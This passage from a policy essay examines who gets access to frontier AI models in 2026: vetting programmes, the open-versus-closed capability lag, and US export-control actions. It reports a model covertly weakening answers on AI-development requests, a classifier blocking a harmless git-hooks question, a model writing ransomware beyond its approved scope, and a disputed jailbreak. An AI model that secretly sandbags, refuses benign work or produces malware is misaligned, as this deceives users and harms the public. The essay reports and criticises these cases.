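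Access also depends on location and customers. Organisations in China and other regions Anthropic doesn't support cannot apply at all. In October the company also listed reasons why an organisation might not get access, including its legal environment, the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access, and a customer base made up mainly of military, intelligence or law enforcement bodies. A small firm can do very little about its country's laws, though it can choose its customers.

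*I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026) is a security researcher's account of using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in April. The safeguards blocked a harmless question about new settings for git hooks, which are small scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves changes to a project. Anthropic approved the researcher's application a few days later, and Claude then wrote ransomware on request, although the approval did not cover it. The programme has changed a good deal since, so this account is better evidence about its early months than about the current tiers.

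In July, Anthropic said it expected to decline some eligible applicants by mistake, and it offered an appeal form. Under its current terms, refused applicants can keep using the general models and apply again after seven days. Supporters of public rules want an independent review, which neither the appeal form nor reapplication provides.

Approval for security work does not lift the biology safeguards, so biologists must go through the separate Life Sciences Verification Program. In June, Anthropic planned to begin with a small number of researchers from life science organisations. This restriction would probably exclude a patient who wants to build a research tool for their own rare disease.

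When OpenAI announced its Trusted Access for Cyber pilot, it invited researchers and teams who needed a still more capable or permissive model to express interest in an invitation-only programme. OpenAI gave no target decision time, and warned that its monitoring might affect developers and security workers while it adjusted the classifiers.

Neither Anthropic's programme page nor OpenAI's announcement gives the number of applications or refusals, or compares results for individuals with those for companies. Anthropic says only that Red Team reviews are taking longer because of high demand. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how often vetting turns away honest people. The published waiting times are targets rather than measured averages, and they have changed. Anthropic aimed to decide within two business days in July and seven in October, and now aims for two days for Defense Access.

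### Data retention

Verified users usually give up some privacy too. Anthropic requires data retention in the security programme so that it can monitor for misuse, except for internal use by organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos models. A lone maintainer is unlikely to have one. When Anthropic introduced its 30-day retention rule in June, it promised to log all human access to the data and to delete the data after 30 days "in almost all cases".

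These terms also limit where people can use the programme. The programme requires human review of automated safety flags by default, but Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, does not yet support this review. For now, Bedrock customers can join only if they have a retention exemption.

For Hugging Face, normal retention would have meant leaving a log full of stolen credentials on another company's servers for up to a month. Hugging Face revoked the credentials, but a clinic or a journalist can't undo the exposure of a patient's diagnosis or a source's name. For some builders, retention could therefore rule out a model that would otherwise accept their requests.

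### Fallbacks and narrower classifiers

Defenders of these safeguards can reply that a fallback is much milder than a refusal, because the user still gets an answer from a very capable model. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that nobody has to use Fable, and that Opus 4.8 remained available on the same conditions as before. If Anthropic had waited for better classifiers, everyone would have been limited to Opus for weeks or months longer, so most builders gained from the early launch.

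Falling back to a second model works well for people who are occasionally flagged by mistake, but it helps much less when someone's whole project is in a restricted field. According to the system card, Fable 5.1 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks because the classifiers consistently divert those tasks to Opus. An unvetted security researcher therefore gains little from the newer model, while vetted competitors can use Mythos. A fallback also helps only if the second model will do the work, and Opus was one of the models that refused to do much of Hugging Face's analysis.

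Supporters can also say that the classifiers are getting narrower. The August and September updates are evidence of this, though Anthropic took the measurements itself, and the June update shows that it can widen the classifiers again whenever it sees a new risk. The August update helped most with requests that Anthropic had little reason to block, such as a patient's question about a blood test. Better classifiers can keep removing such mistakes, but they will do much less for a toxicologist or someone studying closed firmware, because Anthropic intends to block that work until it has vetted the person doing it.

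## What citizens build, and whether open models are good enough for it

Builders blocked by a classifier or rejected by a vetting programme can still use an open-weight model. Whether it is good enough depends on what they want to make, and many home-made tools need far less capability than a frontier model offers.

In early 2026, for example, Mike Masnick, who writes the technology blog Techdirt, had a coding agent (an AI system that writes, runs and corrects programs from a plain description) make a video-conferencing platform on a Saturday that he mostly spent building a fence. Techdirt's *AI Might Be Our Best Shot At Taking Back The Open Web* reports that the platform has features he had wanted for years, and that he has used it for staff meetings. He also replaced a commercial AI editing service with his own version, built into his home-made task manager. When finished articles cluttered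 one of the task manager's lists, he described the problem to the agent and soon had a rule that hid them.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes two tools with a more public purpose. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Its licence keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. In East Africa, farmers point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on the phone. They often have no signal in the field, so a model on an operator's servers would be of little use.

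These cases show what is possible, but they are poor evidence of how common it is. Masnick was building websites in the 1990s and already used several AI tools, and the broadcaster is an institution, not an individual citizen. People whose projects fail rarely write articles about them. Mozilla found that 79% of the developers it surveyed used open models and 71% used closed ones, but those figures don't measure use among people who don't program. A count of non-programmers who made a tool and still used it a year later would be much more informative.

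### What different tools demand

Masnick runs one of Alibaba's Qwen models on his own machine and uses local models when he can. He finds the Qwen model slower and less sophisticated than the frontier models, but good enough for many personal tools. He does not say that a local model built the conferencing platform, so his experience is better evidence that open models can run small tools than that they can write large ones.

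Government tests support this distinction. In July 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested GLM-5.2, which was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent, from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Work | Test | GLM-5.2 (open) | Opus 4.8 (closed) | Mythos Preview (closed) |
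|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering graduate-level science questions | GPQA Diamond | 91.4 | 90.9 | 92.9 |
| Fixing reported faults in existing software | SWE-Bench Verified | 75.3 | 87.1 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting a whole program in another language | PortBench | 41.7 | 60.7 | 80.1 |
| Building exploits for known flaws | ExploitBench | 21.4 | 38.1 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 was as good as the closed models at answering science questions, which is close to what the volunteer's program does when it explains a contaminant. But it did only about half as well as Mythos Preview on PortBench, which requires a model to get an entire program right. CAISI keeps PortBench private, so developers cannot tune their models to it. Zhipu had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on its own software test.

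Open models improved quickly over the summer. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) describes GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic wealthy. According to Mozilla, Kimi K3 led a ranking for building web pages and came within half a point of an OpenAI model on a test of computer terminal tasks. It trailed Fable 5 by 92 Elo points on professional knowledge work, which means graders would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. The difference was larger for very long documents. When tested on finding several facts in a million tokens of text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and the open DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. Developers ran most of these comparisons themselves, so the close results deserve some caution.

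Task length is another useful measure. Mozilla used data from METR, a research organisation that estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model fails half the time. Opus 4.6's limit was about 12 hours, and the closed models' limit was 1.74 times that of the open ones. Mozilla concludes that either kind of model can do a job of under eight hours and that neither can do one of over twelve. These cutoffs are too sharp, since a model at its limit still fails half the time. A builder can retry after a failure, but has to be able to recognise it.

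The newest closed models struggle with some long projects too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test in which the research group gave Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

In restricted subjects, a model with a higher score is not necessarily more useful. CAISI turned off the closed models' external safeguards to measure their full ability to build exploits, so an unvetted builder would not get the performance in the table's last row. In a separate check, GLM-5.2 refused none of ten such tasks, which is why Hugging Face could use it to investigate the July attack. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested.

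### How far behind open models are

Researchers measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding when a closed model first reached an open model's score. The measured lag depends on the test and on what counts as matching that score.

Epoch AI estimates that the best open models lagged leading closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, compared with three months in its earlier study of January 2023 to October 2025. It compared the models on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, it matched the best open model with the most recent leading closed model that was not clearly better. To allow for uncertainty, it resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. It counted an open model as having caught up if that model beat the closed one in at least 5% of the samples.

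The 5% rule favors open models. When Epoch AI required the open model to score higher, the lag rose to six months. A rough check supports the longer figure. The average gap was 8 index points, and Epoch AI found elsewhere that the frontier advances 14 points a year, so closing the gap at that pace would take about seven months.

How far behind a model appears depends heavily on the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) estimates that GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind when it came out, based on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. CAISI found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old by then.

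The gap also depends on when it is measured. Using another Artificial Analysis index, Raschka (2026) found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model that was 64 days old when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December Kimi was still the best open model, and the gap had grown to 93 days. The gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so measuring it only on release dates underestimates how far behind open models usually are. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, which matters to builders whose employers or funders will not accept a Chinese model.

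Open models also lag further behind on private benchmarks, which their developers cannot see. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones and 8 to 10 months on private ones. A builder's own task is more like a private benchmark, because no developer has tuned a model to it, so the longer lag is probably a better guide.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and on simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. One network takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four months on the short tasks and just under seven on the simulated attacks. The lag was 6 to 10 months in AISI's 2025 tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are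 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a similar figure for GLM-5.3. Outside security, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in understanding photos of furniture assembly.

| Estimate | Kind of work | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual and spatial reasoning | About 7 months |
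| AISI, July 2026 | Security | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Security | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | 64 days at release, 93 a month later |

Forecasts that open models will soon catch up have a poor record, though some of these trends suggest that they will. In June the AI company Doubleword extended the trend of a single benchmark and found that the lag would vanish around 3 December. It announced this jokingly in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) and warned that one benchmark was not the whole picture. Raschka published his figure of a 93-day lag on 3 December.

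### Home hardware and falling prices

The largest open models are far too big for an ordinary computer. Mozilla found that the best model that fits on a single server scores 10 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on one graphics processor (GPU) scores 23 points below it. A builder who wants to run everything at home therefore loses much more capability than the open-model lag suggests.

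In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming GPU costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier, according to a copy of the study kept by the Longterm Wiki. This delay starts at the closed model's release, so it includes the time open models take to catch up. Epoch AI warned that the real delay may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular benchmarks. Phones take longer. The investor Tunguz counts 23 months between GPT-4o and a free Google model that matches it on a phone, though his comparison relies on a single coding test.

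Builders can also rent a machine or pay for an API, and the price of a given ability is falling very quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

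*The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate, that the price of a given level of ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year, and notes that much of the progress on hard benchmarks came from models that cost more to run. Last year's ability will soon cost builders almost nothing, but they may see no saving if they always want the newest model.

Closed models are getting cheaper too, so falling prices do not necessarily favour open models. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, considers this one reason why open models threaten the leading companies less than people think. In AISI's tests, the open model GLM-5.2 was still cheaper than the closed Opus 4.6, costing $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 on tasks that both models always solved.

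### One capability over a year

Suppose the volunteer with the water reports also wants to find the town's lead pipes, using forty years of scanned maps and repair records. Suppose too that on 5 December 2026 a new closed model becomes the first that can do this reliably, at $300 for the whole town, but its operator serves only vetted organisations. If the price falls 13-fold a year, the job costs 300 ÷ 13^(t/12) dollars after t months. The table combines this formula with the measured lags.

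| Date | Who can do the job | Price on rented machines |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | Vetted organisations | $300 |
| April 2027 | Anyone, if open models match it in four months | About $128 |
| June 2027 | Anyone, if they take six months | About $83 |
| June to December 2027 | Anyone with a good gaming GPU at home | About $83, falling to $23 |

The later dates are more likely here because reading old maps is visual work, where open models lag by about seven months. The price is also a rough guess, because Roodman and Bye did not measure this kind of task.

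The volunteer saves more than $200 by waiting until summer but loses half a year. That delay would hardly matter if the tool only charted old test results, but this one deals with lead pipes, so families may drink contaminated water for six months longer than necessary unless a vetted organisation does the work for the town.

### Time for defenders

Since attackers wait for open models just as builders do, the lag is also what AISI calls "preparation time" for defenders.

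The latest evidence suggests that the wait for an equally capable open model is about five months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the open model matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, although neither completed the hardest one. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to its partners in June, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November. An independent maintainer who failed Anthropic's vetting in June would have waited until November for an equally capable model.

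A longer lag helps defenders and hurts builders, but narrow restrictions and vetting can reduce this tradeoff. A restriction limited to exploit-writing doesn't delay someone who wants to map pipes. Vetting can give honest security workers early access, provided it doesn't reject too many of them.

The time helps little if repairs do not reach users. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 used Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working exploits for six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each. Browsers at least update themselves within weeks. A critic of open release quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Glasswing had a similar problem, because its partners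 repaired their own code much faster than volunteer maintainers could.

### Whether the wait does lasting harm

By the time open models match the current closed models, the closed models have usually improved. If a competitor's closed model can handle 12-hour tasks, Mozilla's ratio implies that the best open model can handle tasks of about seven hours. A builder who can only use open models will be at a disadvantage for as long as the lag lasts, even if those models keep improving.

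This matters more when being first brings something that latecomers cannot get. Suppose two small firms want to sell leak-detection software to water utilities, and only one has access to the newest model. The other may have an equally good product six months later, after the utilities have signed five-year contracts. Patents and scientific discoveries can work the same way. Masnick doesn't have this problem with his task manager, because nobody is competing with him to build it.

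People inside AI companies have a longer lead over users of open models than published estimates suggest. Raschka and Epoch AI compare open models only with closed models that the public can use or that have enough public benchmark results, and both note that companies may have had stronger models in private. Companies can use their private models to develop the next ones, which might make a temporary lead last.

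There is fairly good evidence that early access to their own best models has not yet given closed developers a lead in capability that open developers can't close. Closed developers have had this access for years, and open developers still follow within months. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag rose from three months to four, but that increase is small, and the two studies cover periods of very different lengths. This evidence does not cover contracts, patents or customers, which a head start of a few months can be enough to secure.

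Some builders may reasonably prefer an older model they can keep. The Information reported in June that developers who had built apps on Fable 5 felt let down when it disappeared shortly after its release, and were becoming more interested in open models. For a tool that a clinic or a town depends on every day, a model that cannot disappear could easily be more valuable than one that is six months more advanced.

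### Sharing a home-made tool

A good model does not solve all of a builder's problems. Masnick accepts that AI-written code can be buggy, insecure and hard to maintain, and that people who can't read it can't check what it does. He replies that these problems matter mostly for software with many users, since nobody else suffers if his own task list fails to update.

That reply no longer holds once a builder shares the tool. If the water program misreads a decimal point in an arsenic result, a whole town could wrongly believe its water is safe. Someone has to check the program's answers against the original reports, and check them again whenever the laboratory changes its format or the volunteer changes the model. An open model that never changes by itself makes this easier.

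Experienced developers cite practical obstacles to using open models more often than poor performance. When Mozilla asked them about the main challenges, 27% named the cost of infrastructure or computing, 26% security, privacy or compliance, 24% maintenance and 23% the difficulty of deploying and hosting the models. Only 17% said the models did not perform well enough. Open models also reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla attributes to poor tooling. People who cannot program would probably find hosting and maintenance even harder.

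Builders also depend on other companies to reach users and data. A builder may need an app store's approval to put a tool on other people's phones, but not to publish it as a web page. Masnick's task manager scans the social network Bluesky for posts that need his attention, which it can do because Bluesky runs on an open protocol. A company that controls access to its network through its own API could cut the tool off, even if the model behind it ran on Masnick's own computer.

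## How companies and governments have used their control over access

Builders can accept someone else's control over a model if the controlling party acts predictably and for the reasons it gives. Decisions by Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government in 2026 provide a fairly good test of whether they do.

| Decision | Who decided | Authority | Published criteria | Notice and appeal | People already building on the model |
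|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Mythos Preview partners, April | Anthropic | Control of its own model | A broad aim, cyber defence | None reported | None, as the model was new |
| Executive order on frontier models, 2 June | President Trump | Presidential powers | Classified threshold | No enforceable rights | No immediate effect |
| Hidden limits on AI research, 9 June | Anthropic | Its terms of use | One paragraph in a long document | No notice to the user | Could get weakened answers without knowing |
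| Ban on foreign nationals, 12 June | Commerce Department | Export control law | None | About 90 minutes, then a lawsuit | Lost both models |
| Partial return of Mythos 5, 26 June | Commerce Department | Export control law | A list of names | List can change "at any time" | Listed organisations got it back |
| GPT-5.6 for about 20 partners, 26 June | OpenAI, at the government's request | No legal order | None | None reported | None, as the model was new |
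| Return of Fable 5, 30 June | Commerce Department | Export control law | Commitments by Anthropic | Ban can return | Got it back from 1 July, with a stricter classifier |
| Trusted partner list, from July | Disputed | Executive order of 2 June | None | None reported | Unclear |

### Choosing the first Mythos partners

Anthropic described the roughly 50 organisations it first chose for Mythos Preview as cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, a description too broad for outsiders to tell who qualified. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, which ran a similar programme called Daybreak, often included major enterprise customers. Including them fits the stated reason fairly well, because the largest customers also run software that millions of people depend on. But a company that mainly wanted to please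 its best customers would have chosen many of the same organisations. To tell the two motives apart, outsiders would need to know which organisations Anthropic turned down and why.

RUSI's Hurel says security researchers complained that they did not understand what kind of access they had. She suggests that Anthropic expanded the group with access on 2 June partly to make amends with European organisations. By the end of the month, Anthropic no longer had sole control over access and was coordinating with the US government on which partners could use Mythos 5.

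### The ban on competing models and Fable 5's hidden limits

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, it began enforcing its ban on using Claude to develop competing models in a way that users could not see. Nathan Lambert quotes the relevant passage from the system card in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Fable would still answer requests for help with frontier language-model development, such as the infrastructure for training a model across many machines, but less well. Anthropic said it could do this by changing the prompt, pushing the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction, or adjusting the model with a little extra training. It did notify users of fallbacks on hacking and biology.

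The system card gave safety reasons. Anthropic worried about speeding up AI development in general, though it was unsure how serious that risk was, and about helping developers who might build equally dangerous models without comparable safeguards. It also wanted a limit that worked even on people willing to break the company's terms.

Keeping such a limit secret makes some sense, because a developer who sees a refusal can rephrase the request or switch to another model. But secrecy deceives honest users. A student who pays for Fable's advice and then finds that their training program runs badly cannot tell whether the idea was wrong or Anthropic had weakened the answer.

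Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic estimated the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The share would be far higher for people who train models. Lambert, who builds open models, wrote that he could not trust the best model in the world to work in his own field. Jeremy Howard objected that Anthropic was keeping its top model for its own frontier research while sabotaging everyone else's, so the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, feared the limits would harm medical research that involves building AI. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopoly.

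Anthropic ended the secrecy on 10 June and apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff". Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that the company would now tell users when it refused a request or sent it to a weaker model. Anthropic also warned that the visible safeguards might produce more false positives while it refined them. The restriction itself was still in force in November.

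It is unclear how far safety explains the restriction. Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares just over a week before the launch, and slowing its competitors helps it commercially even if it makes no one safer. A company that cared only about safety might have imposed the same rule on outsiders, but it would probably also have restricted its own use of the model for speeding up AI development. Howard complained that Anthropic did not do this.

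The way the reversal happened should also worry builders. Several well-known researchers and a former White House adviser complained in public, and Anthropic changed course within about a day. A hobbyist with the same complaint would have had to find one paragraph in a 319-page document, and might still have been ignored.

### The executive order

President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June. It invites developers to give the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers can then work with the government to choose the trusted partners.

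The order describes all this as voluntary, and says its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a rejected organisation could not use it to challenge its exclusion.

One part of the order does favour wider access. It directs officials to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. The water utility in the volunteer's town could benefit, but the order does not mention independent builders.

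### The ban on foreign nationals

Ten days later, the government restricted two models that were already in use. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received the directive at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. Quartz reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes' warning. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

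The letter did not explain the security concern in detail, but officials gave reasons elsewhere. One told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos and that Anthropic had not agreed to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks. Administration officials also said Anthropic had failed to take the jailbreak concerns seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026).

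Many security specialists were unconvinced. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research behind the jailbreak claim and found no risks beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) quotes him as saying that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the ban. The Miami Herald reports that more than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter to Lutnick two days after the directive. Amazon's report included one working exploit, and Anthropic found in its own tests that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce it.

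The critics have the better evidence about the jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but the letter contained no technical findings to counter the company's tests. When a representative asked Kessler whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of another part of the department. The wish to gain time to strengthen government systems is harder to dismiss, because a model can be dangerous in ways that one weak jailbreak does not reveal. But a ban based on nationality was a poor way to gain that time, since an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak.

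There was also no agreed standard for when a jailbreak is serious enough to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on four measures:

- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how much effort an attack would still need
- how easily other people could find the technique

If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure. Anthropic published the proposal as a draft, and a company that wants to keep selling its models helped write it.

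### Whether using a model counts as an export

The government's legal authority to impose the ban was also doubtful. Export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country. The ban is therefore legal only if a model counts as controlled technology and letting someone use it counts as releasing it.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the second step a considerable stretch. A Fable user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the weights or the source code. The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers. But the rules on releases to foreigners in the United States exclude the compiled form of a program, even though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By analogy, the chance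 of copying a model through its answers should not turn ordinary use into an export.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought it lacked that power. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence in listed countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners from all countries. Mayer Brown accepts, however, that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

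Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the US government on 23 June over its loss of access to Fable 5. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) quotes the complaint, which called the model "integral to building and operating its platform". Legion dropped the suit after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Legion's own lawyers. No court settled the matter, so a builder who loses a model in the same way will have to start the legal argument from the beginning.

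### Approved customers

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list. Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could use it too. *Trump Admin Clears Anthropic’s Mythos AI for 100+ US Orgs* (Park, 2026) cites TechCrunch's count of more than 100 American companies and agencies. Fable 5 remained unavailable to everyone, although it had far stronger safeguards than Mythos 5. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes some sense if the government mainly feared that a model would reach the wrong people, because it could specify who used Mythos 5. It makes less sense if the main problem was a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, since Mythos 5 had fewer.

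On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers at the government's request. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that there were roughly 20 and that OpenAI named none of them. OpenAI judged that the strongest version, Sol, did not cross its highest threshold for hacking risk. It complained that such a process "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners". Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, objected that officials were deciding company by company who could use new models, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

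Limiting GPT-5.6 to a preview disrupted builders much less than the ban on Fable 5, because nobody outside the preview had yet built anything on GPT-5.6. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the government approved a broad launch on 8 July, 12 days after the preview began.

The Center, a liberal think tank, warns that officials could use access rules to punish companies they dislike. It cites the administration's wider conflict with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had declared a supply chain risk, but says the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Officials' different treatment of OpenAI does not show whether they were punishing Anthropic. OpenAI had shown them its plans and agreed to limit its release, while Anthropic had not agreed to a pause, so they could have been responding to cooperation as much as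 to past quarrels. Either way, other developers learned that it is safer to agree to a voluntary request.

### Conditions on Fable 5's return

The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began to restore Fable 5 the next day. Anthropic promised to give officials more early access to its models and safeguards, to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks and to set aside significant computing power for government testing and research.

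Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* notes that the department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. "Circumstances" could mean almost anything, so builders cannot judge how likely another ban is.

### Gold Eagle and the trusted partner list

In mid-July the government launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which officials and companies find and fix software flaws. A source told CNBC that Gold Eagle would also put the White House in charge of approving which companies can use new models. One of CNBC's sources said partners in future rollouts would need explicit government approval. A White House official denied this, saying the government does not approve releases and that decisions on their timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

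*The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) treats White House approval of users as a fact, but relies on CNBC's sources and adds no independent confirmation. The executive order gives the clearinghouse no role in approving users. A separate clause lets developers and officials choose early partners together, so the White House may be right that no rule requires approval, and companies may still feel unable to release a model without it. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's voluntary path.

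On 4 August, officials met leading AI companies to go over the finished framework for reviewing models, but the White House did not plan to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) says that only participating companies would see the details. Citing people familiar with the framework, Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) reports that it covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, but doesn't clearly define either phrase. During a review of up to 30 days, developers would have to limit their own employees' access to the model.

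*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the White House plan to vet AI models exempts open ones. Their developers avoid a review, but Nolan found that some worried customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval. The exemption also covers the Chinese open models that concern Washington most.

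Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, criticised the secrecy, calling the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". By September a coalition of left and right was asking the White House to publish the framework (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). That month The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership of the trusted partner programme as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

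Secrecy also affected allied governments. On 25 September, Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House wanted to see new OpenAI and Anthropic models before British testers did because "they're American companies". Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the model launched in June.

The companies still made many access decisions themselves at the end of the year. Anthropic, for instance, vets Mythos 5.2 customers itself and involves the government only in the top tier of its security programme. If officials must approve partners, the requirement probably applies mainly to early access and the most sensitive uses, not to every Mythos customer.

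### What each kind of control puts at risk

The most immediate danger for a finished tool is that its model will be withdrawn. In June the damage was limited because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and older models such as Opus 4.8 stayed available. The same letter would have disrupted far more work if it had come a year after launch. Greenberg Traurig warns that some companies' tools adopt the latest model automatically, so a builder could lose a model without having chosen it. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) cites the research firm Gartner, which said June was the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using, and expected it to happen again.

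Secret access criteria do the most harm before an organisation has built anything, because it cannot tell whether to apply, what to change after a refusal, or whether a competitor got better treatment. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving early access to the Republican National Committee but not the Democratic National Committee before an election. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders could not rule it out if the list of partners were unpublished.

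Companies can use access rules to serve their commercial interests even when those rules are public. Anthropic publishes its ban on competing models, but the ban still protects it from competition by its customers. Government programmes can create a similar advantage, because, as RUSI's Hurel points out, being a trusted partner may help a company win contracts. Builders can sometimes avoid one company's self-interested rules by switching to another operator, but not if the leading operators have similar terms.

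Exclusion by nationality is different because the builder can do nothing to remove it. A French engineer working in Ohio on a temporary visa could have passed every identity check and still been barred by the June directive. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban also covered cyber defenders from international partners. Switching to another American operator offers limited protection, since the government could send that operator the same kind of letter. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that Chinese open models would be an attractive back-up for some uses.

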